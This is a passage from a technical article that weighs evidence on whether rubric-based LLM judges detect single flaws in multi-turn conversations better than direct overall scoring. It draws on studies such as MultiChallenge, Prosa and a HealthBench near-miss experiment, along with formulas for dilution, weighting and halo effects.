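A strong direct judge can therefore respond clearly to one flaw in a conversation, at least with this much help from the prompt. The pairwise prompt defines the seven flaws and tells the judge that the worse conversation has exactly one bad response. The prompt for single conversations says that there may be one, and its scoring guide reserves 4 to 6 for a conversation with one moderate flaw and 10 for a clean one. A judge that found the flaw and followed the guide would therefore score the two conversations about 4 to 6 points apart. A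 judge asked only for an overall score would have to think of looking for a missed clarification and then decide for itself how many points to deduct.

### Average scores and single flaws

In other tests, direct scores look dependable even without a very strong judge. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) of IBM Research graded the tasks that developers use to test customer-service agents. Each task describes what a user wants and how the agent should respond. The researchers damaged sets of about 100 airline or retail tasks by swapping the expected responses among 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tasks in each set. Gemini 2 Flash then scored from 1 to 10 how well each expected response matched its task. The average score fell steadily as the share of damaged tasks increased, in both domains and for tasks generated by each of five models.

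The material was benchmark tasks, not conversations, and the prompt listed four things to check and described the levels of the scale. But the model returned a single score, so the result does count in favor of direct judging. It also fits with the poor detection rates in other tests, because an average needs much less from a judge than a single verdict does. If intact tasks average $\mu_0$ and damaged ones average $\mu_1$, the average for a set with a damaged share $f$ is

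$$\bar{y}(f) = \mu_0 - f(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

The average score falls in a straight line as the share of damaged tasks rises, provided that damage lowers scores even slightly on average. Suppose that damage lowers a task's score by one point and that each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. For a single task, the damaged version would score below the original only about 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. But if 80% of a set of 100 tasks were damaged, the average would fall by 0.8, nearly three times the standard deviation of the difference between two such averages.

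Gemini 2 Flash may have been roughly this kind of judge. The averages for this measure showed a clear trend, but Gemini agreed only modestly with a human annotator, who was one of the authors, about which tasks were bad. Their scores on 50 individual tasks had a rank correlation of 0.35.

The damage was also much larger than in *RankJudge*. An expected response taken from another task may concern a different user, booking and request, so most of it is wrong. The steakhouse reply gets one fact from five turns earlier wrong but fits the budget, the neighborhood and the noise requirement. A developer checking thousands of conversations to see whether a new version of a chatbot is much worse can use a fairly insensitive judge. To find the one conversation in which a vegetarian was sent to a steakhouse, the developer needs a judge with a high detection rate on single flaws and few enough false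 alarms that someone can read everything it flags.

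## Studies that score the same conversations both ways

We can state the claim for rubrics as a test. Take one judge model and a set of conversation pairs in which one version is known to be worse. Score every pair twice, once by asking for an overall verdict and once with a rubric. The claim holds if the rubric separates better from worse more reliably:

$$d_{\text{rubric}} > d_{\text{direct}}$$

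Here $d$ is the standardized drop. If a study reports only which version won, the equivalent of a larger $d$ is a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. Everything except the rubric should stay the same, including how much text the judge reads and how many times it grades. Few studies meet all of these conditions.

### Medical answers with one planted error

The closest match is *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026). They selected 254 English conversations from HealthBench, each with 8 to 10 physician-written criteria, and took a high-quality reference answer for each question. GPT-4.1 turned each reference answer into a "near miss" by introducing one clinically meaningful error and leaving the rest unchanged. It might drop a warning sign, change how urgently the patient should seek care, delete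 a contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment) or add reassurance the case doesn't support.

GPT-4.1 was also the judge. It read the two answers side by side, gave each a total and chose one of them or "same". Each pair went through six runs, three in each order, and the majority verdict counted. The judge worked under four conditions:

- no rubric
- a generic rubric of six fixed criteria, such as clinical correctness and awareness of risk
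- a rubric that GPT-4o wrote for the particular question in one step
- a rubric from a pipeline built on Llama 3.3 70B, which searches medical websites, splits the evidence into single facts, works out what the user needs, drafts criteria and checks the draft for gaps

The rubric writers worked from the user's question and did not see the altered answer.

| Condition | Win rate | Tie rate | Loss rate | Score gap | AUROC |
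|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.185 | 0.787 | 0.028 | 0.832 | 0.794 |
| Generic rubric | 0.278 | 0.704 | 0.018 | 1.878 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o rubric | 0.304 | 0.686 | 0.010 | 4.972 | 0.975 |
| Pipeline rubric | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.000 | 8.658 | 0.977 |

A win means that the judge preferred the undamaged answer, so the win rate measures how often the judge detected the damage, with ties counted as misses. The best rubrics doubled the win rate, almost entirely by turning ties into wins, since the judge rarely preferred the damaged answer under any condition.

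Even with the best rubrics and both answers to compare, the judge preferred the safe answer in fewer than four pairs out of ten (a win rate below 0.4). GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a stronger judge might tie less often with or without a rubric.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how many bad answers a score catches, and how many good ones it wrongly flags, as the cut-off between them moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Maiga and colleagues apply AUROC within pairs and define it as the probability that the average gap between the two answers is positive.

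Under the definitions used, an AUROC of 0.977 and a win rate of 0.382 can both be right if most ties concealed a small gap in the correct direction. The judge was prompted to answer "same" when the totals were very close. A gap in one or two of the six runs would also make the average positive while leaving the majority verdict a tie. The totals therefore contained information missing from the verdicts, and a developer who averaged the totals over several runs would detect more than one who read only the verdicts.

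The score gap is the least useful column because the conditions use different scales. It grew tenfold between the first condition and the last, but the rubrics also offer different numbers of points. The generic rubric's weights add up to 13 points. One of the pipeline's rubrics, written for a 74-year-old's question about life expectancy with mild heart trouble, offers 69 points before penalties. If that example is typical, the average gap is about 14% of the available points with the generic rubric and about 13% with the pipeline's.

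The generic rubric deserves more attention than the study gives it, because it accounts for almost half of the improvement in win rate despite containing nothing about the particular patient. Chen, Maiga and colleagues also found that it covered 4.2% of the physicians' own requirements, compared with 40.8% for GPT-4o's rubrics and 50.2% for the pipeline's. GPT-4o's rubrics covered nearly ten times as many requirements as the generic one, but using them instead raised the win rate by less than three percentage points.

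A likely reason is that the generic criteria mention red-flag symptoms, urgency, contraindications and overconfident reassurance, and GPT-4.1 planted errors of these kinds. Much of the benefit may come from telling the judge what kind of error to look for. The pipeline's instructions have a similar advantage because they require a heavily weighted criterion for every red flag and contraindication.

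The experiment has no harmless edits, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and the low loss rates are no substitute for one.

### Criteria that reject good work

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) fills part of that gap, although it tested reports rather than conversations. It gave the same judges correct and flawed reports and varied what they had to check. When the judges gave a free-form verdict, they passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports that missed a finding (100% with Claude Sonnet, 83.3% with Haiku and 75.0% with Opus). The prompt had not asked them to check for completeness.

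Six hand-written checks caught every flaw and passed 95.8% of the correct reports. This effect is larger than in the medical study, and this study also measured false alarms. The layout of the checks hardly mattered. They also caught every flaw when written as a single paragraph for the judge to read as a whole, and passed 97.9% of the correct reports.

Checklists written by a model made the opposite error, passing only 0% to 4.2% of correct reports, depending on the judge. Cutting the list to its four highest-ranked criteria raised the pass rate only to 20.8%. Such a checklist would still score very well on a test that contained only damaged reports.

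*Time to REFLECT* (2026) compared the two approaches on errors made by AI research agents. Fine-grained judging did better than holistic judging on both the agents' final reports and the steps leading to them. Explicit rubric dimensions suited the reports better than the steps. For the steps, they replaced a single decision with a harder task, because the judge had to search a long record for evidence and distinguish several similar types of error.

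### MultiChallenge: a question that contains the clue

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, produced the most striking figures in favor of rubrics on multi-turn material. Their benchmark has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, with an average of five. Each ends with a user message that a model must answer, and human raters decide whether the answer passes. The conversations cover four kinds of difficulty:

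- *Instruction retention* tests whether a model still obeys a rule from the first turn. In one example, a user organizing a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, then asks for historical films several turns later.
- *Inference memory* tests whether a model connects a request with something the user mentioned in passing. A user looking for a restaurant adds that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.
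- *Reliable versioned editing* tests whether a model can return to an earlier draft of a document, such as the schedule before the last change, and edit that version correctly.
- *Self-coherence* tests whether a model stands by what it said earlier. In one case it has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi, and the user then suggests that only choosing a book remains.

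Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tried two ways of grading the answers, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The direct judge read the whole conversation and received general conditions for passing or failing that category. The other judge read only the final answer and a yes-or-no question that a human had written for that conversation. For the nut allergy, the question is whether any of the recipes contain nuts. Each question is an instance-specific rubric with one criterion.

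| Category | Conversations | Direct judge's agreement with humans | Agreement with a specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | 44.4% | 92.3% |
| Inference memory | 113 | 37.5% | 94.6% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | 31.8% | 94.9% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 31.1% | 94.1% |
| Overall | 273 | 37.3% | 94.0% |

The direct judge's figures are very low for a choice between pass and fail. The human raters passed the six models' answers only about 23% of the time, so a judge that failed every answer without reading it would have agreed with them about 77% of the time.

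These figures also give a rough idea of how many bad answers each method caught. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that humans passed, $A$ the judge's agreement with them and $x$ the share of bad answers that the judge failed. If agreement is the plain percentage of matching verdicts, then

$$\frac{A-\pi}{1-\pi} \le x \le \frac{A}{1-\pi}$$

The lower limit assumes that the judge passed every good answer, and the upper limit assumes that it passed none. With $\pi$ at 23.4%, the direct judge caught between 18% and 49% of the bad answers, and the judge with the specific question caught at least 92%. This measure differs slightly from the detection rate in tests on altered conversations, because the bad answers have no undamaged originals. The results still suggest that the direct judge was far too lenient.

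Sirdeshmukh and colleagues point to a probable cause. GPT-4o passed only about 12.5% of these tests itself, so it often missed the same details when judging others. A person who writes "do any of these recipes contain nuts?" has already noticed that the allergy matters, which is the difficult part, so the judge only has to know which ingredients are nuts. The diet criterion in the steakhouse example helped the judge in the same way.

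The selection of tests also favors the question. It had to be one that current models could answer, and the benchmark leaves out conversations for which no such question was possible. The 94% is a fair estimate for cases chosen to suit the method, but probably too high for arbitrary conversations.

The choice of judge model matters even when the question is good. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) replaced the earlier judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised agreement with humans by more than 5 percentage points. They also revised 54 tasks, tightening some questions and removing cases where several answers could reasonably count as correct.

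### Prosa: agreement between judges

The criteria in *Prosa* came from a model instead of a person. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had 16 chatbots answer its 1,000 chats. Three judges from different companies, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, then scored every answer under three protocols. In the holistic protocol, the judge read the checklist of criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10. In the other two, it answered yes or no for each criterion, using the full set in one and a filtered set in the other.

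| Protocol | Average rank correlation between judges | Models with the same rank, least similar pair of judges | Average gap between neighboring models | Gap from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, checklist as guidance | 0.986 | 7 of 16 | 2.24 | 33.5 |
| Separate verdicts, all criteria | 0.998 | 14 of 16 | 2.22 | 33.3 |
| Separate verdicts, filtered criteria | 1.000 | 16 of 16 | 3.26 | 48.9 |

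Because the holistic judge also had the checklist, the first two rows compare ways of using the same criteria. Separate verdicts made the ranking depend less on the judge. With one overall score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro, a model from its own company, first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. With separate verdicts on the filtered criteria, all three judges produced the same ranking, so the cheapest one, at about $2.10 per chatbot, could be used to save money.

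Judging each criterion separately did not widen the gaps between chatbots, however. The average gap between neighbors was 2.24 points with one score and 2.22 with the full rubric. The 47% increase came from the filtering, which mostly spread the same differences over a wider scale. If the removed criteria had not separated the chatbots at all, as with those that every chatbot passed, cutting the list from 12,920 to 8,408 would have multiplied every gap by 1.54. The observed factor was 1.47.

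The perfect agreement also needs some caution because the filters used the same three judges' verdicts on the same 16 chatbots. One filter removed any criterion that the two top-scoring chatbots failed and the lowest-scoring one passed. A fairer test would choose the criteria on one group of chatbots and check the agreement on another. But 14 of the 16 ranks already matched before any filtering, so the filters did not create most of the agreement.

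Judges can also agree because the rubric biases them all in the same way. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria using sample answers that included one of its own and one from Gemini 3 Pro. Those two chatbots finished first and third. They may deserve those ranks, but a rubric based partly on their answers would favor them whichever model applied it.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It split rubrics into small criteria and had a model rewrite those that a panel of five judges disagreed on. The judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with humans did not improve. *Prosa* is good evidence that rubrics make judges more consistent, but it does not yet show whether they make judges more accurate, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

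### One judge, two scores

Two other studies had a single judge score the same conversations both ways. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested emotional-support chatbots with a model playing users in distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 57 complete conversations, three for each of 19 qualities. It first gave a score from 1 to 10, using a scale that described each band, then answered five yes-or-no questions about the same quality. The second score was the share of passes multiplied by 10.

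The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and the average for one quality, avoiding unwelcome returns to a painful subject, fell from 7.3 to 3.3. In one example, an older man mentions that his father beat him as a child, then changes the subject to the cost of his medication. Several turns later, one chatbot brings the abuse back up in a gentle, therapeutic tone. The judge using the ordinary 1-to-10 scale detected this fault, though an overall impression could easily miss it because the reply sounds kind. It gave the conversation a 4, compared with 9 for a chatbot that followed the user's lead.

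Chacón Sartori concludes that the yes-or-no questions correct inflated scores and restore the judge's ability to detect differences in quality. The lower average doesn't show this, because a judge can be stricter without being more sensitive, and the second prompt told it to give no benefit of the doubt. The gap between the best and worst chatbots barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.79 points. Claude Opus 4.7 did overtake GPT-5.5, but each chatbot had only one conversation per quality. When Chacón Sartori repeated the conversations, Opus's score for offering crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10.

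*MULTIVERSE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used conversations about images, most of them four turns long. GPT-4o gave every reply both a checklist result and a quality score from 1 to 10. The two had an $R^2$ of 0.44, so either score accounts for 44% of the variation in the other. This relationship is moderate even though the same model judged the same reply both ways and had the checklist and a reference answer to guide it. The methods capture partly different things, but without known defects in the replies, we can't tell which is right when they disagree.

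### RUBICON: criteria learned from good and bad chats

An older approach derives criteria from the differences between conversations that people have already labeled. For *RUBICON*, Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) collected 100 real conversations between programmers and a C# debugging assistant. Two experienced developers labeled each conversation as good or bad according to whether the assistant gave real help. In a trial where they labeled 20 conversations separately, they agreed on 17. Half of the 100 conversations were used to learn the rubric and the other half to test it.

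GPT-4 first picked out up to three reasons why each training conversation had gone well or badly. It then turned these reasons into a large pool of short statements, such as one saying that the assistant gave no specific debugging guidance. A selection program chose ten positive and ten negative statements from the pool. To score a new conversation, GPT-4 rates its agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, which the method converts to a number from 0 to 10. The final score is

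$$\text{NetSAT} = \sum_{\text{positive}} e_i - \sum_{\text{negative}} e_j$$

where $e$ is the converted rating. The total can range from −100 to 100.

Biyani and colleagues compared their rubric with three others. They produced the first by running SPUR, an earlier method for learning criteria from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on the same training conversations. The second was the Bing rubric, which SPUR's developers had published for Bing Copilot. An engineer made the third by replacing seven of the Bing rubric's criteria with ones about debugging.

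| Rubric | Gap between good and bad conversations | Share labeled with high confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 3.0 | 28% | 58% |
| Bing | 11.0 | 58% | 70% |
| Bing, adapted by an engineer | 11.3 | 64% | 76% |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% |

RUBICON's gap was nine times as large as SPUR's and about two and a half times as large as that of the Bing rubrics. The selection program optimized partly for a wide gap, so a large gap on new conversations shows that the criteria carried over, but it doesn't mean more correct decisions. RUBICON judged 38 of 50 test conversations correctly, the same number as the rubric that an engineer had adapted by hand. The clearer gain is in the share of conversations with scores far enough from the cut-off to be labeled with over 90% precision, which rose from 64% to 84%.

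All three alternatives are rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether RUBICON beats a direct judge. It did show early on that the choice of criteria matters a great deal, even when the same model applies them to the same conversations.

### What else changed along with the rubric

A rubric rarely arrives alone. The table lists what else differed between the conditions in each study, and what its result measures.

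| Study | Source of the criteria | Other differences | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Maiga and colleagues | Fixed list, GPT-4o or a search pipeline | Medical knowledge from the web; six extra model calls per question; different point totals | Sensitivity, on single answers |
| *Rubrics Carry the Standard* | People or a model | Knowledge in the hand-written checks | Sensitivity and false alarms, on reports |
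| Sirdeshmukh and colleagues | People who knew what each test was about | Judge reads only the last answer; tests chosen to suit the question | Agreement with humans |
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | GPT-5.2, after reading three strong answers | Yes-or-no verdicts replace a 1–10 score; filtering on the chatbots under test | Agreement between judges |
| Chacón Sartori | Five questions for each quality | Stricter instructions; coarser scale | Change in scores |
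| Lee and colleagues | Two models, with human checks | Reference answer available for both scores | Correlation between the two methods |
| Biyani and colleagues | GPT-4, from labeled conversations | No direct judge; criteria selected for a wide gap | Separation of labeled conversations |

Knowledge of the right answer is probably the most important of these differences. In the FBI study, judges missed far fewer factual errors when they were given a reference answer, even without a rubric. Criteria written by someone who knows the right answer give the judge some of the same information. A fair baseline would give the direct judge the information in those criteria as ordinary prose and still ask for one verdict.

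Only two of these studies come close to changing the scoring format while keeping the criteria the same. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges caught the same flaws whether the checks were written as a list or a paragraph. In *Prosa*, judges distinguished between chatbots equally well whether they scored the criteria together or separately, but they agreed more closely when they scored them separately. On this evidence, the content of the criteria helps a judge find faults, and scoring them separately mainly makes the result depend less on which judge is used.

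Extra computation is harder to assess. The pipeline of Chen, Maiga and colleagues uses about 10,900 tokens and 43 seconds to write each rubric. A direct judge could use the same amount of computation to average more gradings, but it would gain little here because the judge ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated outputs nearly identical. More reasoning before the verdict would be a better use of the computation, but the study did not test this.

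The form of a judge's answer affects results even without a rubric. When the 21 judges in *RankJudge* scored conversations one at a time from 1 to 10, their ranking correlated at 0.809 with the ranking from side-by-side comparisons. Some judges were better at one task than at the other. If a study moves from a 1–10 score to yes-or-no verdicts, its results may therefore reflect the new scale as well as the criteria.

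None of these studies has the same judge score damaged multi-turn dialogues with and without a rubric, and such comparisons appear to be very rare. Chen, Maiga and colleagues planted controlled errors, but only in single answers, and they leave longer consultations to future work. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used real multi-turn failures, but their rubric judge didn't read the conversation. *RankJudge* has suitable dialogues, but its standard prompt already lists the flaws to look for, so it has no plain direct judge for comparison. A direct test of the claim would score *RankJudge*'s pairs once with a bare request for a score and once with separate criteria, and would include harmless rewordings to count false alarms.

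## Why separate criteria can raise or lower sensitivity

The argument that a rubric should detect more than a direct judge has four premises:

- A criterion makes the judge look for a defect that it might otherwise pass over.
- A yes-or-no question is easier to answer correctly than a request for an overall grade.
- Errors in several verdicts partly cancel out in the total.
- A total built from many verdicts has more levels than a 1–10 score, so good conversations don't all bunch near the top.

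Directed attention has the best support, since results on both the planted medical errors and the MultiChallenge conversations were better when the criteria described the kind of error present. But criteria can also direct attention to the wrong things. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Without a rubric, it was right 55.6% of the time. With criteria that GPT-4o had written from the question alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. When GPT-4o read eight sample answers before writing the criteria, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Four of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, so the criteria may also have contained hints about the right answer.

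Narrow questions are not always easier to judge. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human graders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best agreement was 0.601 for a single overall score, 0.414 for three traits and 0.321 for six. Each figure comes from a different set of essays, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) found a similar pattern among people on a single set of 140 English essays, nearly all by learners. Its 12 raters, selected for consistency, agreed at 0.579 on overall quality and at between 0.409 and 0.542 on ten narrower aspects.

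All these traits were scored on graded scales. A yes/no question such as "Do any of these recipes contain nuts?" is easier than choosing between 3 and 3.5 for vocabulary because the judge can check the ingredients for nuts. A fair test of the premise would have the same judge assess the same trait both with a yes/no question and on a graded scale.

Scores sometimes bunch near the top, as in the emotional-support conversations that averaged 8.49 out of 10, but some judges score too low. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models scored lower than people on six of seven datasets with graded criteria, including three of the four dialogue sets. Human raters put 36.3% of their essay scores in the top two levels, while none of the models put more than 4.2% there. A rubric also has a ceiling, because once a conversation meets every criterion, its total can't reflect any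 further difference in quality.

### One flaw among ten criteria

Whether errors cancel out depends on how many criteria the flaw affects. Suppose a rubric has $k$ equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The original conversation meets every criterion, and the damaged one fails $m$ of them.

A criterion that the conversation meets gets a pass with probability $1-e$. One that it fails gets a mistaken pass with probability $e$. Each affected criterion therefore lowers the expected total by $(1-2e)/k$. A single verdict has a variance of $e(1-e)$, so the average of $k$ verdicts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/k}$. Dividing the drop by this noise gives the standardized drop:

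$$d = \frac{m(1-2e)}{\sqrt{k\,e(1-e)}}$$

With an error rate of 10%, one grading of each version gives these results:

| Rubric and flaw | Drop | Noise | $d$ | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, which the flaw affects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 81% | 9% |
| Ten criteria, one affected | 0.08 | 0.095 | 0.84 | 60% | 34% |
| Ten criteria, all affected | 0.80 | 0.095 | 8.43 | almost 100% | 34% |

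The nine unaffected criteria in the second row contribute nothing to the drop, but each adds its own noise, which makes the flaw harder to detect. In the third row, every criterion contributes to the drop, and the errors average out. Since $d$ is proportional to $m/\sqrt{k}$, a flaw must affect at least four of ten criteria before the total detects it better than one well-chosen question.

The hypothetical direct judge in the restaurant example had a standardized drop of 1.4. With a 10% error rate and one relevant criterion, a rubric would show a larger drop only if it had three or fewer equally weighted criteria.

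The right value for $e$ depends on the comparison, because a mistake that the judge makes on both versions of a conversation cancels out in the difference and doesn't count toward $e$. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation with a different random seed. That implies an $e$ of about 0.01. At that rate, $d$ is 9.8 with one criterion and 3.1 with ten, so even the diluted signal would be easy to detect.

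Mistakes cancel less completely when a developer compares different conversations, such as the outputs of two versions of a chatbot. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges check 2,793 verdicts on research reports. The judges agreed on 80.8% of verdicts about core findings and 74.2% of those about nice-to-have details. If they erred equally often and independently, these figures would imply error rates of about 11% and 15%. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the true rates are probably higher, and a 10% error rate is a fairly optimistic assumption for this kind of comparison.

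Shen and colleagues derive a more general version of the same ratio:

$$\Xi = \frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ measures how strongly each criterion favors the better response, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes the errors' sizes and correlations. A larger $\Xi$ lowers the upper limit on the chance of choosing the wrong response.

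They use this result to argue for splitting broad criteria into finer ones, and their method expands the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. But the argument depends on every criterion favoring the better response at least slightly. If two conversations differ by only one flaw, the value in $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is zero for every criterion that the flaw doesn't affect. A long rubric can therefore be good at identifying a generally better answer but poor at detecting a single bad recommendation.

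### Weights, vetoes and separate results

Unequal weights can protect the criteria that matter most. If a flaw affects only criterion $j$, then

$$d_j = \frac{w_j(1-2e)}{\sqrt{e(1-e)\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The restaurant rubric had weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. With a 10% error rate, these weights give a $d$ of 2.1 for recommending a steakhouse to a vegetarian, compared with 1.2 under equal weights. Whoever sets the weights also decides in advance which flaws will be hard to detect, because flaws on the minor criteria get a lower $d$. For an unfriendly tone, it would be 0.4 instead of 1.2.

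*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which unweighted criteria favor a wrong answer. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher because those two minor criteria together count for more than the essential one. Overlapping criteria can cause a similar problem. In a second example, about longer opening hours, a response gets credit three times for a single recommendation and beats one that explains both benefits and drawbacks.

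Tests of different weights have had mixed results. On PPE, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Shen and colleagues reached 71.2% accuracy with equal weights, 72.6% with weights chosen by a model, and 73.7% with weights that reduce the influence of correlated criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applied the last method to a fixed set of criteria and verdicts, and found no consistent improvement. The effects may be small partly because two ordinary answers usually differ in several ways, so many criteria help to separate them and no single weight matters much. Weights should matter more when the answers differ by only one flaw.

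A veto goes further and fails any conversation that fails an essential criterion, so high scores on other criteria can't make up for the flaw. But each veto adds a chance of rejecting a good conversation by mistake. With a 10% error rate, one veto would wrongly reject 10% of good conversations, five would reject 41%, and ten would reject 65%. Vetoes are therefore best kept to a few criteria that the judge can check very reliably.

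Reporting each criterion separately avoids dilution without requiring a choice of weights, but it can also produce many false alarms. With ten criteria, 61% of harmless edits would change at least one verdict from pass to fail in a single comparison.

Separate results are much more useful when averaged over many conversations. Suppose a developer grades 200 conversations from each of two chatbot versions, and the new version ignores a dietary restriction in one conversation out of ten. The pass rate for the diet criterion would fall from 90% to 82%, which is 2.3 times the standard error of the difference. The average total over ten criteria would fall by 0.008, or 0.8 times its standard error. The developer would probably notice the drop in the diet pass rate but miss the drop in the average total.

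### The halo effect

The calculations so far assume that the errors are independent. The halo effect, long known to psychologists from human ratings, breaks this assumption. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may also give it too high a mark for grammar. Bannò and colleagues trace the effect to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike on a "constant error" in ratings.

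In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on language models. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Each edit was meant to damage one quality and any broader qualities that include it. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on ten separate qualities and on overall quality. The table gives the average fall in score for five of the edits, with the third column calculated from the paper's results.

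| Edit | Quality it targets | Average of ten qualities | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that conflicts with the source | 3.68 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.62 | 1.70 |
| Unsupported details within sentences | 2.17 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Unsupported sentence added | 1.01 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The confusion is clearest with the conflicting facts, which lowered the fluency score by 2.80 points even though a false sentence can be fluent. Telling the model to rely only on the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged.

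In these results, averaging ten separate scores produced almost exactly the same drop as asking for one overall score when the text contained conflicting facts or spelling mistakes. The score for the targeted quality fell further, and for spelling it fell more than twice as far. When a sentence was added, the overall score barely moved but the score for unsupported content fell by a full point, which is the best example of a criterion directing the model's attention. A dedicated criterion didn't help when the model couldn't recognize the damage, as with sentences in the wrong order. The models are old and the texts were not conversations, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

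Halo can therefore raise or lower sensitivity, and either could happen with the steakhouse recommendation. If one serious flaw lowers the verdicts on unrelated criteria, the total falls further than the dilution formula predicts, but the separate verdicts no longer show what the problem is. If a warm and polished reply raises all the verdicts, including the one on the flaw, the total falls less than the formula predicts.

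Correlated errors also average out less. If every pair of verdicts has an error correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$d = \frac{m(1-2e)}{\sqrt{k\,e(1-e)\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}}$$

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides plausible values for $\rho$. Twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The study measured halo as the correlation remaining between the five scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's harshness. In a follow-up test of six cheaper models, median halo was 0.31 when one call produced all five scores and 0.16 when each score had a separate call. Halo fell for five of the six models.

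These correlations differ somewhat from correlations between yes-or-no errors, but they give a rough idea of the effect. With ten criteria, all affected by the flaw, $d$ would fall from 8.4 to 4.3 at a correlation of 0.31, and to 5.4 at 0.16. If the flaw affected only one criterion, $d$ would fall from 0.84 to 0.43 and 0.54, respectively. Separate calls recover part of the benefit of averaging, but they don't prevent dilution when the flaw affects only one criterion.

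Sunkavalli found no evidence that halo is worse in language models than in people. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of two trained human raters. Repeating the grading made the models' scores more stable but not more accurate, since repetition doesn't remove shared errors.

### Can an overall score replace the separate ones?

If halo were strong enough, a judge's score for one aspect would tell us little more than its overall score. Bannò and colleagues tested this by asking three models to score each aspect separately, then overall quality. They compared both sets of scores with the human reference scores for each aspect. The table gives the rank correlations for three of the ten aspects.

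| Grader | Asked for | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | the aspect | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.340 |
| | overall quality | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | the aspect | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.457 |
| | overall quality | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | the aspect | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
| | overall quality | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.724 |
| One human rater | the aspect | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.696 |
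| | overall quality | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.750 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate better than its separate scores for those aspects did. Llama's separate scores for complexity and logicality were better predictors than its overall score, and Qwen's were slightly better. All three models were poor at scoring willingness to communicate directly, and their overall scores predicted it much better.

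This is weaker evidence against separate criteria than it seems, because the human reference scores hardly differed from one another. The scores for overall quality correlated with those for the three aspects at between 0.976 and 0.993, so any good measure of overall quality would do well on every aspect, even if the judge could separate the aspects perfectly.

Bannò and colleagues also ran a stricter test, closer to the problem of finding one flaw. They looked for aspects on which a learner was unusually weak compared with the same learner's other aspects, which a single overall score can't show. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where labeling every aspect as weak would score about 12, GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7, Llama 30.9 and Qwen 28.3. A single human rater averaged 31.4. The separate scores did contain some information about these weaknesses, but none of the graders identified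 them very reliably.

### Verdicts that the criteria don't explain

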